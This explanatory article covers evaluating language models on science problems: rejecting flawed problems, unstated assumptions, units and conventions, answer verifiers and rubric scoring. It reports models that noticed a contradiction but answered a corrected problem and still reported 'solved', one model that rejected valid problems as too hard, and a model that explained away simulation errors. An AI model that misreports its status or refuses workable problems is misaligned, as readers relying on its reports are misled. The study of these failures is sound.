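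Since faulty reference answers are common, Yang and Wang solved every problem with two independent numerical methods and required the results to agree to one part in a million. A third program, the structural simulator OpenSees, confirmed the flaws in three of the five kinds. The 14 models had no tools and no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer, and they scored rejection separately from the ability to solve valid problems.

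### The beam and the gauge

One pair concerns a 7.8 m beam resting on a bed that pushes up wherever the beam sinks into it but cannot pull the beam down. The beam carries a load of 130 kN near the middle and a load of 510 kN 1.6 m from the right end. The heavier load presses the right side down and tips up the left, so the leftmost 2.15 m of the beam lifts off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 mm. The loads and the stiffness of the beam and bed allow only this position. A gauge at the left end shows this rise in the valid version, but in the flawed version it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 mm.

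Four models handled the flawed version differently. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra calculated the rise, pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also noted that the reading was inconsistent, but disregarded it, gave the answers for the beam that lifts off, and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the left end had stayed down. Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading without questioning it.

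Fable 5.1's reply was typical of the better models. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic, together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, though they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved". Eight disregarded a contradictory gauge, two replaced an impossible load with the largest one the beam can bear, and one treated a supposedly tight disk as loose. In the twelfth, Opus 5 calculated with the impossible load and returned a number that doesn't correspond to any state of the beam.

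These 11 replies are not bad answers for an engineer who reads them in full. Yang and Wang call setting the gauge aside a natural repair, but it is still a choice, and an engineer at a real site might choose differently. When a measurement contradicts a calculation, the gauge may be broken, or the bed may be softer on one side than the calculation assumes. A program that reads only the status "solved" would miss that choice. Answer-only grading could miss it too. The eight gauge replies give the same answers as the valid version, so if whoever wrote the problem had mistyped the gauge reading and stored those answers as the reference, all eight would have received full marks.

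Language models judged whether each reply had stated the flaw. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the replies without seeing which model had written them, and GPT-6 Astra settled their disagreements. All three were among the 14 models tested, and no human expert checked the labels. The count of corrected problems is better supported, because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the solutions, and all 11 matched a possible version of the problem.

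The figure of 12 in 90 comes from only one run per model, and results can vary widely between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23 of the 30 flawed problems in that run. It rejected 26 and 29 in two repeats, but only 12 in a retest with the same prompts that began about a day after the first round. Yang and Wang could not determine whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its behaviour varies that much.

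### Solving and rejecting

Models that are good at solving problems are not always good at rejecting flawed ones. The table shows first-round results for six of the 14 models. The "solved" column covers a separate set of 25 problems without flaws.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Valid problems wrongly rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
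| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Opus 4.8 solved more problems than GPT-5.5 but rejected a quarter as many flawed ones. Across all 14 models, the rankings for solving problems and for rejecting flawed ones broadly agree, with a correlation of 0.70. A model's solving score therefore helps predict how well it rejects flawed problems, but it can't replace testing for rejection directly.

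The last row shows why the valid versions are needed. The open model gpt-oss-120b looks better than Opus 4.8 on the flawed problems alone, with ten rejected, but it also rejected 14 valid ones. Its stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

Weaker models also failed differently. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 did the calculation that exposes the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it on 21 of the 30. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the replies in which it did not reject the problem, and in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible state.

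### Offering a different status

The label "cannot solve" fits poorly when a model has just solved a corrected version of the problem. In the retest, Yang and Wang gave four Anthropic models each problem twice, once with the original choice and once with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve". The new form also asked for the type of defect and a reason, but didn't tell the model to look for defects. Each cell shows the count with the original form, then the count with the new one.

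| Model (pairs) | Flawed rejected | Valid solved | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Rejection rose to almost 100%, so much of the earlier failure came from the form rather than an inability to detect the flaw. But the new form did more than let the models report flaws they had already detected. Most of Opus 4.8's earlier failures had not mentioned the flaw at all, yet it now rejected every flawed problem, probably because being asked for a defect made it look for one.

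Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems that they had accepted before. Sonnet 5.5 had little room to improve, and its loss slightly outweighed its gain. Nobody has checked whether the models identified the true flaw in their reasons for the new rejections.

### Right method, no assumptions

An impossible problem at least contains a contradiction for a model to find. Silence is harder to notice when the problem is sound and the method is right. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models to write code for predicting risks. One task was to predict whether someone will report a child to a welfare hotline again within six months. The agency needs to know this risk for the case in which it does not investigate. Its records, however, also include children whom it did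 investigate and whose families then received help. One accepted method is to fit the model only to the cases that the agency left alone:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Here X is the recorded facts about a case, Y is whether a new report followed, Y(0) is whether one would follow without an investigation, and T = 0 marks the cases that were not investigated. The equation requires, among other things, conditional ignorability, which means that for cases with the same recorded facts, the agency's decision to investigate was unrelated to the risk.

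This assumption matters because the code can underestimate the risk when staff act on information missing from the records. For example, 100 calls might look identical in the records even though half of the callers sounded alarmed. If, without an investigation, a new report would follow in 50% of the alarming cases and 10% of the calm ones, the true risk is 30%. But if staff investigated exactly the alarming cases, the code would estimate the risk from the calm cases alone and predict 10%.

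In one version of the prompt, Zhang and Coston told the models to use this method, and nearly all the responses did. Of the responses from the six older models that used the right method, only 2.4% (13 of 534) named any assumption it needs, compared with 21.1% (95 of 450) for the five newer models. The standard was lenient, because a response had to name only one assumption and did not have to discuss whether it was plausible.

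The low rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Zhang and Coston instead described how investigations affect later reports and let the model choose its method, the newer models named an assumption in 133 of the 139 child-welfare responses that could be scored. So these models can usually state the assumption, but tend to omit it when the user dictates the procedure. The omission is a problem because such a user may not know what the procedure requires.

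Claude Opus 4.8 did the scoring, and one of the researchers agreed with its labels for assumptions in 98 of 105 responses from newer models. The researchers did not run the code, so their study measures unstated assumptions in responses with a correct method, and the results may not be the same for responses with a correct number.

### Drawing assumptions out

A model can also make an assumption in code without stating it. In *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, Hammad and Nojiri (2026) had small open models write programs to analyse particle collisions. One request asked for a plot of a reconstructed particle mass between 100 and 250 GeV. In nine of ten runs, the program used the plot's limits to select data, discarding every collision outside them. These nine programs kept 1,205 collisions, whereas the tenth kept 1,777.

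Anyone who repeated the analysis as a check would most likely have got 1,205 again and felt reassured. Hammad and Nojiri had built two further stages to catch such errors, one to reconstruct what the program computes and another to compare this with the request. Neither caught the extra rule in any of the nine runs. A model more than twice as large made the same mistake all ten times. The problem disappeared only when the researchers explicitly required the selection in the request.

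They also tried asking in advance. Before any programming, a model had to name up to three choices that the request left open. Over 70 runs on seven requests it raised 208 issues, which the researchers sorted as follows:

- 47 were choices that the request really left open;
- 143 were choices that the request had already settled;
- 11 were sensible cautions about the physics;
- 7 were alternatives that the model had invented without any basis in the request.

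Only about 3% of the issues were therefore pure invention, but more than two thirds were unnecessary. The limit of three also led the model to leave out real questions. One request called for the program to reject collisions that contain a certain kind of particle jet, without specifying which jets to examine. Without the limit, the model raised this issue in nine of ten runs. With the limit, only one of the 29 issues it raised for that request was this one.

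A longer list of assumptions is thus not always better. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) found that models often predicted experimental results less accurately after writing out their own background knowledge, which tended to introduce misleading assumptions. The negation step helps a reader shorten the list by dropping any assumption whose negation would leave the result unchanged.

### Experts leave things unsaid too

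Penalizing a model for leaving an assumption unstated may seem unfair, because no derivation states everything it relies on. A physicist who solves the falling-stone problem for a colleague doesn't mention air resistance either, and a grader who required every assumption to be stated would have to fail most textbook derivations.

That is right for the colleague, who knows the assumption and when to stop using the formula. Someone who copies t = √(2h/g) into a spreadsheet and enters 2,000 m knows neither. In the child-welfare example, the analyst who dictated the method may well know what it requires, but the person at the hotline who reads "10%" probably doesn't, and may leave a child unvisited because of it. In the beam example, five of the 11 replies that corrected the problem explained the correction only in their prose, where an engineer would find it but a program would not.

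If a physicist leaves out air resistance without saying so, we can usually assume that they thought of it, or would if asked. This inference is weaker for models. GPT-6 Luna, for example, approved worksheets that lacked a correction it usually made itself. Examiners can avoid guessing by requiring models to state their assumptions as part of the task, as Su and colleagues do in *SciIF*.

For everyone else, a reasonable rule is that a response should state an assumption if negating it would change the answer in some case where the reader is likely to use the result. Under this rule, Response D doesn't need to mention air resistance in a physics class that only drops stones from rooftops, but it should for anyone who might drop something lighter or from much higher up.

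## Missing units and unstated conventions

Response D leaves out a unit as well as an assumption. Anyone who reads its formula can work out that "2" means 2 seconds, because the problem gives the height in metres and g in metres per second squared. A reader who sees only the 2 can't tell whether it means seconds, which would be right, or minutes, which would be wrong.

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or time, and a unit is an agreed amount of it, such as the metre. The choice of units and the choice of which direction counts as positive are both conventions, which change the written answer but not the physical fact. For example, the landing of a stone at 20 m/s can also be described by a speed of 72 km/h, or by a velocity of −20 m/s if upwards is positive.

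### The dimensional check

A length cannot equal a time, so the two sides of a correct equation must have the same dimension. This gives a test that a program can run on every line of a derivation:

1. Attach a dimension to every quantity. The height h is a length, g is a length divided by a time squared, and a pure number such as ½ has no dimension.
2. Carry the dimensions through each operation. Multiplying two quantities multiplies their dimensions, and taking a square root takes the root of the dimension. Quantities can be added or subtracted only if their dimensions agree, and the input of a logarithm, exponential or sine must have none.
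3. Compare the two sides. If their dimensions differ, the equation is wrong.

In the check on the falling-stone problem, Response E gets the same result as Response A because their text is identical.

| Line | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D: t = √(2h/g) | time | √(length ÷ length/time²) = time | passes |
| B: t = h/g | time | length ÷ length/time² = time² | fails |
| C: h = gt² | length | length/time² × time² = length | passes |
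| C: t = √(2h/g) | time | time | passes |

The check catches B, which has the right number but units of s², but it passes both lines of C. The ½ missing from C's first line is a pure number, so leaving it out doesn't change the units. Signs don't affect the units either, so h = −½gt² would pass. If two such errors cancel, as in C, the check misses both.

A dimensional check can also flag a correct line. With g = 10 m/s², h = 5t² correctly gives the distance the stone falls, but the 5 stands for 5 m/s². A program that treats the 5 as a pure number will find a length on one side and a time squared on the other. The check therefore works best on equations before numbers are substituted, and it can test little in a response that contains only numbers.

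Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CMPhysBench*, a benchmark of 520 problems in condensed matter physics and related theory, print an example of a wrong factor that the check would miss. The problem concerns a particle of mass M that decays into two identical particles of mass m, and asks for its average lifetime τ. The reference answer is

τ = (8πM/μ²) · (1 − 4m²/M²)^(−1/2),

where μ measures the strength of the interaction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro derived this and finished by checking the units. In the system that particle physicists use, M and μ are both energies and a time is one divided by an energy, so M/μ² is a time, as it should be. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote 32π instead of 8π. Their lifetime is four times too long, and it would have passed the same check.

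### A molar mass of 12

Wrong units can do more damage inside a calculation than in its final answer, because nobody may look at them there. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, document how a researcher with no background in the field used GPT and Claude to simulate a furnace in which methane deposits a layer of carbon on copper. The simulation needed the density of a gas, which is

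ρ = PM/(RT),

where P is the pressure, M the molar mass (the mass of one mole), R the gas constant and T the temperature. Claude's code contained two separate errors in this calculation.

In one case, the code divided by the molar mass M when it should have multiplied by it. A dimensional check catches this error because the result no longer has units of mass per volume. Chiang and He rewrote the formula and checked its dimensions.

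In the other, Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 kg/mol, which made the density-related calculation wrong by a factor of about 1,000. A dimensional check does not catch this error, since both values are a mass per mole. The number 12 is correct in grams per mole, so storing "12 g/mol" in the code and converting it automatically would have prevented the mistake.

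A rough estimate would have revealed the error. At 300 K and atmospheric pressure, a gas with a molar mass of 12 kg/mol would have a density of 487 kg/m³, about half that of water.

Nothing in the simulation revealed the errors. When GPT's version contained a molar-mass error and a faulty density formula, almost no methane disappeared at the copper surface, which GPT explained as normal for a slow reaction. In another run, GPT set the speed of the incoming gas to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The error remained for 13 further prompts because the test at that stage checked only the shape of the flow, not its magnitude.

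Even the corrected results are easy to misread. The table of final models lists an initial deposition rate of 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ for GPT's version and about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for Claude's, but GPT's rate is in moles per square metre per second and Claude's is in kilograms. A mole of methane weighs 0.016 kg, so Claude's rate is about 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ in moles, almost ten times GPT's.

This is a single researcher's experience with one simulation, so it shows how such errors can stay hidden but not how common they are.

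### Five conventions

The correct gas speed of 3.45 m/s depends on a convention. Chiang and He give the flow as 100.5 "standard" cubic centimetres per minute, meaning the volume the gas would have at a standard temperature and pressure. The speed of 3.45 m/s follows if the standard temperature is 0 °C. Some flow meter manufacturers use 20 °C, and the same reading then corresponds to 3.21 m/s.

The table gives five more examples. In each row, both answers describe the same fact.

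| Convention | One choice | Another choice | To convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of work, for a gas that does 200 J of work as it expands | work done on the gas: −200 J | work done by the gas: 200 J | change the sign |
| Sign of the metric, for a particle with energy 5 and momentum 4 | E² − p² = 9 | p² − E² = −9 | change the sign |
| Fourier transform of e^(−x²/2) | √(2π) · e^(−k²/2) | e^(−k²/2) | divide by √(2π) |
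| Natural units, for the lifetime above with M = 10 GeV, μ = 1 GeV and negligible m | 251 GeV⁻¹ | 1.65 × 10⁻²² s | multiply by ħ = 6.58 × 10⁻²⁵ GeV·s |
| Standard state, for two gas molecules that join into one at 25 °C | 4.0 kJ/mol (at 1 atm) | −3.9 kJ/mol (at 1 mol/L) | subtract 7.9 kJ/mol |

If a gas takes in 500 J of heat and does 200 J of work, its energy rises by 300 J under either sign convention. The formula is ΔU = Q + W = 500 − 200 if W is the work done on the gas, and ΔU = Q − W = 500 − 200 if W is the work done by the gas. A response that takes the second formula from one textbook and the sign of W from another gets 500 − (−200) = 700 J, which is wrong.

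**Metric.** In relativity, the squares of energy and momentum combine with opposite signs into a quantity on which all observers agree. Some textbooks give the plus sign to energy and others to momentum, so the result for the particle in the table, which has mass 3, is either 9 or −9.

The Fourier transform splits a function into waves by integrating f(x)e^(−ikx) over all x. The transform and its inverse need a combined factor of 1/(2π) to recover the original function. Some authors put the whole factor in the inverse, while others put 1/√(2π) in each.

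Particle physicists often use natural units, which set the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ to 1, so a lifetime can be expressed in units of inverse energy. This shortens formulas but weakens dimensional checks. With c = 1, the correct formula E = mc² and the incorrect E = mc³ both become E = m.

**Standard state.** The value in the table is the reaction's standard free energy. Its sign gives the direction the reaction runs when every gas is at its standard concentration. A gas at 1 mol/L is about 24.5 times as concentrated as one at 1 atm, and higher concentration favours molecules combining, so the sign can change with the choice of standard. The two values differ by RT·ln(24.5), or 7.9 kJ/mol. Both give the same final mixture, but a reader who sees only "4.0" and takes it for the 1 mol/L value will get the direction of the reaction wrong.

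### Converting before comparing

To grade such answers fairly, a grader has to find out which convention each answer uses and convert one to the other's convention before comparing the numbers.

Suppose the reference answer for the expanding gas is W = −200 J, where W is the work done on the gas. One response uses ΔU = Q − W and gives W = 200 J. In that formula, W is the work done by the gas, so the grader changes the sign, gets −200 J, and marks the answer correct. Another response uses ΔU = Q + W and also gives W = 200 J. This formula uses the same convention as the reference, so no conversion applies and the answer is wrong.

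Suppose a problem is to find "the work", without specifying what does the work, and the response is only "W = 200 J". The answer is right under one reading and wrong under the other, so the grader can't mark it without knowing which reading applies. The grader could accept both signs, but then the answer would no longer test whether the model got the sign right.

The best remedy is to state the convention in the problem, for example by asking for the work done on the gas. A response that doesn't state a convention then has to follow the problem's. For the decaying particle, the answer with 32π is wrong because the problem gives the full interaction without a factor of ½. That answer would be correct if μ were defined with an extra ½ in the interaction, which is a common choice when the two products are identical.

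Some conversions need more than a factor or a sign. A temperature of 80 °C is 353 K, but a temperature rise of 80 °C is a rise of 80 K. A grader has to know whether the answer should be a temperature or a temperature change.

### How close is close enough

After conversion, the grader still needs a tolerance. The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing out and back, is 2π√(L/g) for small swings. For a length L of 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s², this is 2.006 s. A response that used the rule T = 2√L instead would get 2.000. The rule fails the dimensional check because the square root of a length is not a time, but the answer is 0.3% too low, so it would pass under the 5% tolerance that Ren and colleagues use.

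The rule works because 2π/√9.81 happens to be close to 2 when lengths are in metres and times in seconds. For the same pendulum measured in feet (3.28 ft), the rule gives 3.62. On the Moon, where the period would be 4.9 s, it still gives 2.

A stricter tolerance does not solve the problem. Someone who derives the correct formula and uses g = 10 m/s² gets 1.987 s, which is almost 1% too low. At a tolerance of 0.5%, the grader would reject this sound derivation and accept the invalid rule. The grader cannot accept the derivation and reject the rule at any tolerance, because the rule's answer is closer to the reference.

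Whether an answer falls within a percentage tolerance can also depend on the convention. If the reference answer is 80 °C and a response gives 90 °C, the error is 12.5%, and the answer fails a 5% tolerance. In kelvin, the same temperatures are 353 and 363, so the error is 2.8% and the answer passes. The same problem arises with any scale whose zero is chosen by convention, including those for many energies.

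Formulas need a different measure of closeness. Wang and colleagues count the changes needed to turn the response's formula into the reference formula, and convert the count into a score out of 100. Of the five methods they compared, this score agreed best with human experts, with a correlation of 0.90. But it measures how similar the formulas look, not how close their values are, so the lifetime with 32π scores 77.5 even though it is wrong by a factor of four.

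### What automatic verifiers do with units

Several groups have built verifiers, programs or models that compare a scientific answer with the reference answer. Units can lead them to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

Rejecting a correct answer is the better-documented error. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a different benchmark from the PHYSICS collection of university exam problems, reports that existing graders failed to match 600 nm with 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m. The paper's own grader applies a set of rules, including unit conversions, and sends a language model every answer the rules reject. On a human-labelled test set, the rules alone were right 38.6% of the time. Adding a general-purpose verifier model raised this to 83.3%, and training that model on physics answers raised it to 95.9%. The test set deliberately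 included many answers rewritten in equivalent forms, so rules probably do better on ordinary answers. The language model also can't correct the rules when they accept a wrong answer, because it receives only the answers they reject.

Strong general models have difficulty with rewritten answers too. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite reference answers, for example changing 7.16 mm to 7160 μm or 0.00716 m. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly judged fewer than half of the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. These were hard cases, chosen partly because other models disagreed about them, and the result does not separate unit conversions from algebraic rewriting.

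*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An et al., 2025) gave a small model a Python interpreter for calculations and a tool for converting units. The model scored 91.9% on a difficult set of verification problems, compared with 88.7% for o3. The paper also sorted the mistakes of existing verifiers into 15 types. Calculation errors made up 25.1%, format errors 16.1%, and errors of precision or interval boundaries 7.8%. None of the types was for units, so any unit errors were counted under other types.

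The conversion tool can't correct a wrong input from the model. In one published example, the model had to compare −7.00 kJ/mol with a reference of 5.48 × 10²² eV/mol. It left out the minus sign, entered 7.0 and got 4.37 × 10²². The verdict of "incorrect" was right because the sizes differ. But if the answer had been −8.78 kJ/mol, the sizes would have matched, and the same mistake would have hidden the wrong sign.

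Accepting an answer without its unit, by contrast, is often deliberate. Feng and colleagues instruct their verifier to pass a correct number that lacks units, giving "16" for 16 km and "20" for 20 dB as examples. Omitting the unit is harmless in the first case if the question asks for kilometres. It is riskier in the second because decibels are logarithmic, and a gain of 20 dB multiplies power by 100. A model that wrongly calculates a 20-fold increase in power could answer "20" and pass. The SCI-Verifier study goes further and instructs the answering models to leave the unit out of the boxed answer.

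### Rare errors and missing units

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the incorrect answers of 17 models into eight types of error, with more than one type allowed per answer. Of the 6,476 labels in their table, only 49, or 0.8%, were for errors in units or dimensions, and no model had more than six of these. Misused concepts or physical models accounted for 58% of the labels, and mathematical or logical mistakes for 26%.

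Yet Su and colleagues, whose *SciIF* checks whether a response states its units, found that correct answers often omit them. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns mistakes in wrong answers and the other concerns omissions in correct ones. If a response contains only numbers, a grader cannot tell whether the model handled units properly without writing them down or ignored them and reached the right answer by luck, as happened in response B.

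The 0.8% figure probably also understates the problem because GPT-4o had no category for conventions, and the lifetime with 32π counts as a mathematical mistake. Some answers are also formulas in symbols that the problem supplies, so they have no units to get wrong.

Evaluators can easily ask for the missing evidence. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) had models write the unit in a separate field. In one version of the training, a judge scored the unit separately from the number, with a weight of 0.10 for the unit and 0.50 for the answer. A model that gave the right number with the wrong unit therefore lost about a tenth of its reward, whereas under the instructions to Feng and colleagues' verifier, a model that omits the unit loses nothing.

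## Rubrics that score the reasoning as well as the number

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points, that a grader uses to score a response. A grader who scores the unit separately from the number is already using a small rubric. Teachers have long used rubrics to give marks for working, and evaluators of language models now use them to distinguish responses that would get the same score if only the final answer were graded.

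### Building a rubric for the stone

A 10-point rubric for the falling-stone problem could look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Assumption: says that air resistance is negligible | 1 |
| Governing equation: starts from a relation that holds for a fall from rest at constant acceleration | 3 |
| Algebra: gets from that relation to t by valid steps | 2 |
| Number: gives 2 as the final number | 3 |
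| Unit: gives the time in seconds | 1 |

Each criterion should be atomic, meaning that it covers one requirement and the grader only has to answer yes or no. Response D, for example, has the right formula but no unit. If a criterion read "solves the problem correctly and states the result properly", graders would have to decide how much the missing unit matters, and they could easily disagree.

It also helps if a criterion describes something visible in the text. When Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write rubrics for mathematics problems, they banned words such as "accuracy", "rigor" and "clear thinking" from the criteria and asked instead for actions a grader can observe, such as writing the distance formula correctly.

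A fair rubric accepts other valid methods. For example, a response could use conservation of energy to find the landing speed, v = √(2gh) = 20 m/s, and divide by g to get 2 s. If the governing-equation criterion read "writes h = ½gt²", this correct solution would lose 3 points, and probably the 2 for algebra as well. Mang and colleagues give the example of a proof that four points form a square. Their rubric has to accept proofs that use sides, angles or diagonals, as long as the properties proved are sufficient to show that the shape is a square. Proving only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because that is also true of a rhombus.

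A more open criterion requires the grader to know more physics. A grader can apply "writes h = ½gt²" just by comparing formulas, but to apply "starts from a relation that holds for a fall from rest", the grader has to know which relations hold in that case.

The grader also must not give marks for work that the response doesn't show. A bare "2 s" earns 3 points for the number and 1 for the unit. Without this rule, a grader might assume that anyone who got 2 s used the right formula, and award all ten points, just as answer-only grading would.

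### Scoring five responses

We add Response F to see how the rubric scores a wrong answer. F matches A through √4 = 2 s, but then copies the number under the root and reports "4 s" as its final answer.

| Criterion (points) | A: full derivation | B: t = h/g | C: two slips that cancel | D: no unit, no assumption | F: wrong final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
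| Governing equation (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Algebra (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Number (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Unit (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **3** | **4** | **8** | **7** |

Response E has the same text as A, so it also scores 10. A rubric can't detect that the model never used the derivation it wrote.

Response C scores 4, the same as a bare "2 s", which seems right for a derivation that doesn't support its answer. But the score depends on how the governing-equation criterion is worded. If it read "writes a correct relation between height and time", C would earn another 3 points, for a total of 7, because its second line, t = √(2h/g), is correct even though its first line, h = gt², is wrong.

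### Three ways to combine the points

Under additive scoring, a response passes if its total points reach the pass mark. Under all-must-pass scoring, it passes only if it meets every criterion. Answer-gated scoring checks the final number first and counts the other points only if that number is right. The results below use a pass mark of 7.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only grading | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
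| Additive | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| All must pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Answer-gated | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The best rule depends on what the score is for. A teacher who wants to know whether a student can derive the time of a fall may be happy to pass F, but someone who has to avoid the falling stone shouldn't rely on its answer of "4 s". All-must-pass scoring protects both of them, but it rejects D for a missing "s" and an assumption that hardly matters here, just as it rejects B for a false formula. Answer-gated scoring fails sound responses when the reference answer is wrong.

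Another weakness of additive scoring is that a response can fail any one criterion in this rubric and still pass, even if that criterion is the governing equation. The pass mark is 7 out of 10, and no criterion is worth more than 3 points. An evaluator who considers the equation essential can make it worth 4 of the 10 points or require it separately.

Some evaluators report average credit instead of using a pass mark. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) do this in *PhysScope* for physics problems with diagrams, where calculations can earn partial credit for visible derivation steps. They point out that a difference in average credit can't generally be converted into a difference in the number of fully solved problems. For example, ten responses like D average 80%, as do eight perfect responses and two blank ones.

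### FrontierScience: seven points out of ten

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a well-known benchmark from OpenAI, uses additive scoring with exactly this pass mark. It has two sets of problems. The public version of the olympiad set has 100 short-answer problems, written by former medallists and coaches of national teams. The research set has 60 tasks in physics, chemistry and biology, written by scientists, who judged that each would take at least three to five hours.

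Each research task has its own 10-point rubric. In a task about waves in a plasma, a response earns 1 point for keeping only the first two terms of an infinite sum, 1.5 points for deriving the condition under which the waves grow, and 0.5 points for recognising that a negative value of a certain quantity makes them grow. GPT-5 grades each response, given the task and the rubric. A response succeeds if it gets at least 7 points in total.

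The guidelines call for independent criteria that a grader can assess objectively, but some criteria combine multiple requirements. In a chemistry task, to earn one point, the response must explain why the reaction needs a highly active catalyst and say that one family of catalysts is much more reactive than another. A judge has to decide how much credit to give a response that does only one of these. Another criterion gives a third of a point only if the response contrasts the method with other ways of making such polymers, a comparison the task doesn't explicitly require.

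The prompt also instructs the judge to treat the rubric as correct even if it thinks the rubric is wrong. This keeps the judge from inventing its own standards, but any mistake in the rubric carries over into the score.

At release, GPT-5.2 was the best model overall, with 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set. Newer models, such as the GPT-6 family, have since replaced it, but the gap between its two scores is still instructive. Some of the gap surely reflects the difference between solving exam problems and doing research, but the two percentages also measure different things. The olympiad score is the share of final answers that matched a reference answer. The research score is the share of responses that earned at least 7 points, so a response with 6.5 points counts the same as one with zero.

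The pass mark alone can make a large difference. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 1 point each, and a model meets each of them 55% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it meets at least seven is

P(7) + P(8) + P(9) + P(10) = 16.6% + 7.6% + 2.1% + 0.3% ≈ 27%.

A model that earns more than half of all points could therefore score about 25% on the benchmark. This is only an illustration, because real criteria aren't independent, but it shows that a 25% score doesn't mean the model gets a quarter of the work right.

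The selection of problems also affects the gap. The writers had to revise any olympiad problem that an internal OpenAI model answered correctly, and they discarded or heavily changed research tasks on which a model scored highly. Each score depends partly on how strict its filter was. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows what a physicist from a neighbouring field would score. An evaluator could separate the effects of difficulty and grading by writing rubrics for the olympiad problems and grading the same responses with and without them.

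### SciIF: asking for the evidence

A FrontierScience response can lose points for omitting something the prompt did not request. In *SciIF*, Su and colleagues put the criteria in the question. Their 334 university-level problems cover biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Each problem has one to five requirements from a fixed list of ten, and the prompt lists the evidence that the response must contain. Four of the ten requirements concern the conditions of the solution: assumptions, boundary conditions, range of applicability and units. Another four concern terms and symbols, and two concern numerical and experimental methods.

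Su and colleagues score the answer's correctness separately from whether the response meets the requirements in the instructions. Programs check the requirements they can check reliably, and two judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, check the rest. The judges must look for explicit evidence and not infer what is missing. A response meets a requirement only if both judges agree. Under all-must-pass scoring, it complies with the instructions as a whole only if it meets every requirement.

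The requirements are stricter than their names suggest.

- For assumptions, the response has to state a key assumption, explain how it affects the method, and connect it to a specific step.
- For the range of applicability, it has to name the approximation, say where it is valid, and describe how it fails elsewhere.
- For units, it has to give the units of the key variables when they first appear, keep them consistent, and include a short dimensional check.

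Response A scores 10 out of 10 on the stone rubric but would fail all three of these. It includes the assumption of no air resistance, but not the explanation that this assumption keeps the acceleration at g and therefore lets h = ½gt² be used. It gives "2 s" without a check that √(2h/g) has units of time.

The table shows how often some of the models met these requirements.

| Model | Assumptions | Range of applicability | Units |
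|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 32.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3% | 30.6% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 52.5% | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 26.5% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

No model met the applicability requirement in more than a third of cases. Without the information this requirement covers, someone might use the stone formula for a fall of 2,000 m.

The strong models answered more than 80% of the problems correctly. But on the 274 problems with more than one requirement, GPT-5.2, the best model, met every requirement only 29.6% of the time. SciIF measures whether a derivation is checkable, in the sense used for the five stone responses. A sound derivation can easily fail that test, so these results don't show that the responses that missed a requirement were unsound.

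### Collapse or multiplication?

Compliance falls steeply as the number of requirements grows. Su and colleagues call this "compositional collapse" and attribute it to the difficulty of coordinating several requirements in one derivation. But a score that requires meeting every criterion falls with each added criterion even if coordination poses no difficulty. If a model meets each of three independent criteria 60% of the time, it meets all three only 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

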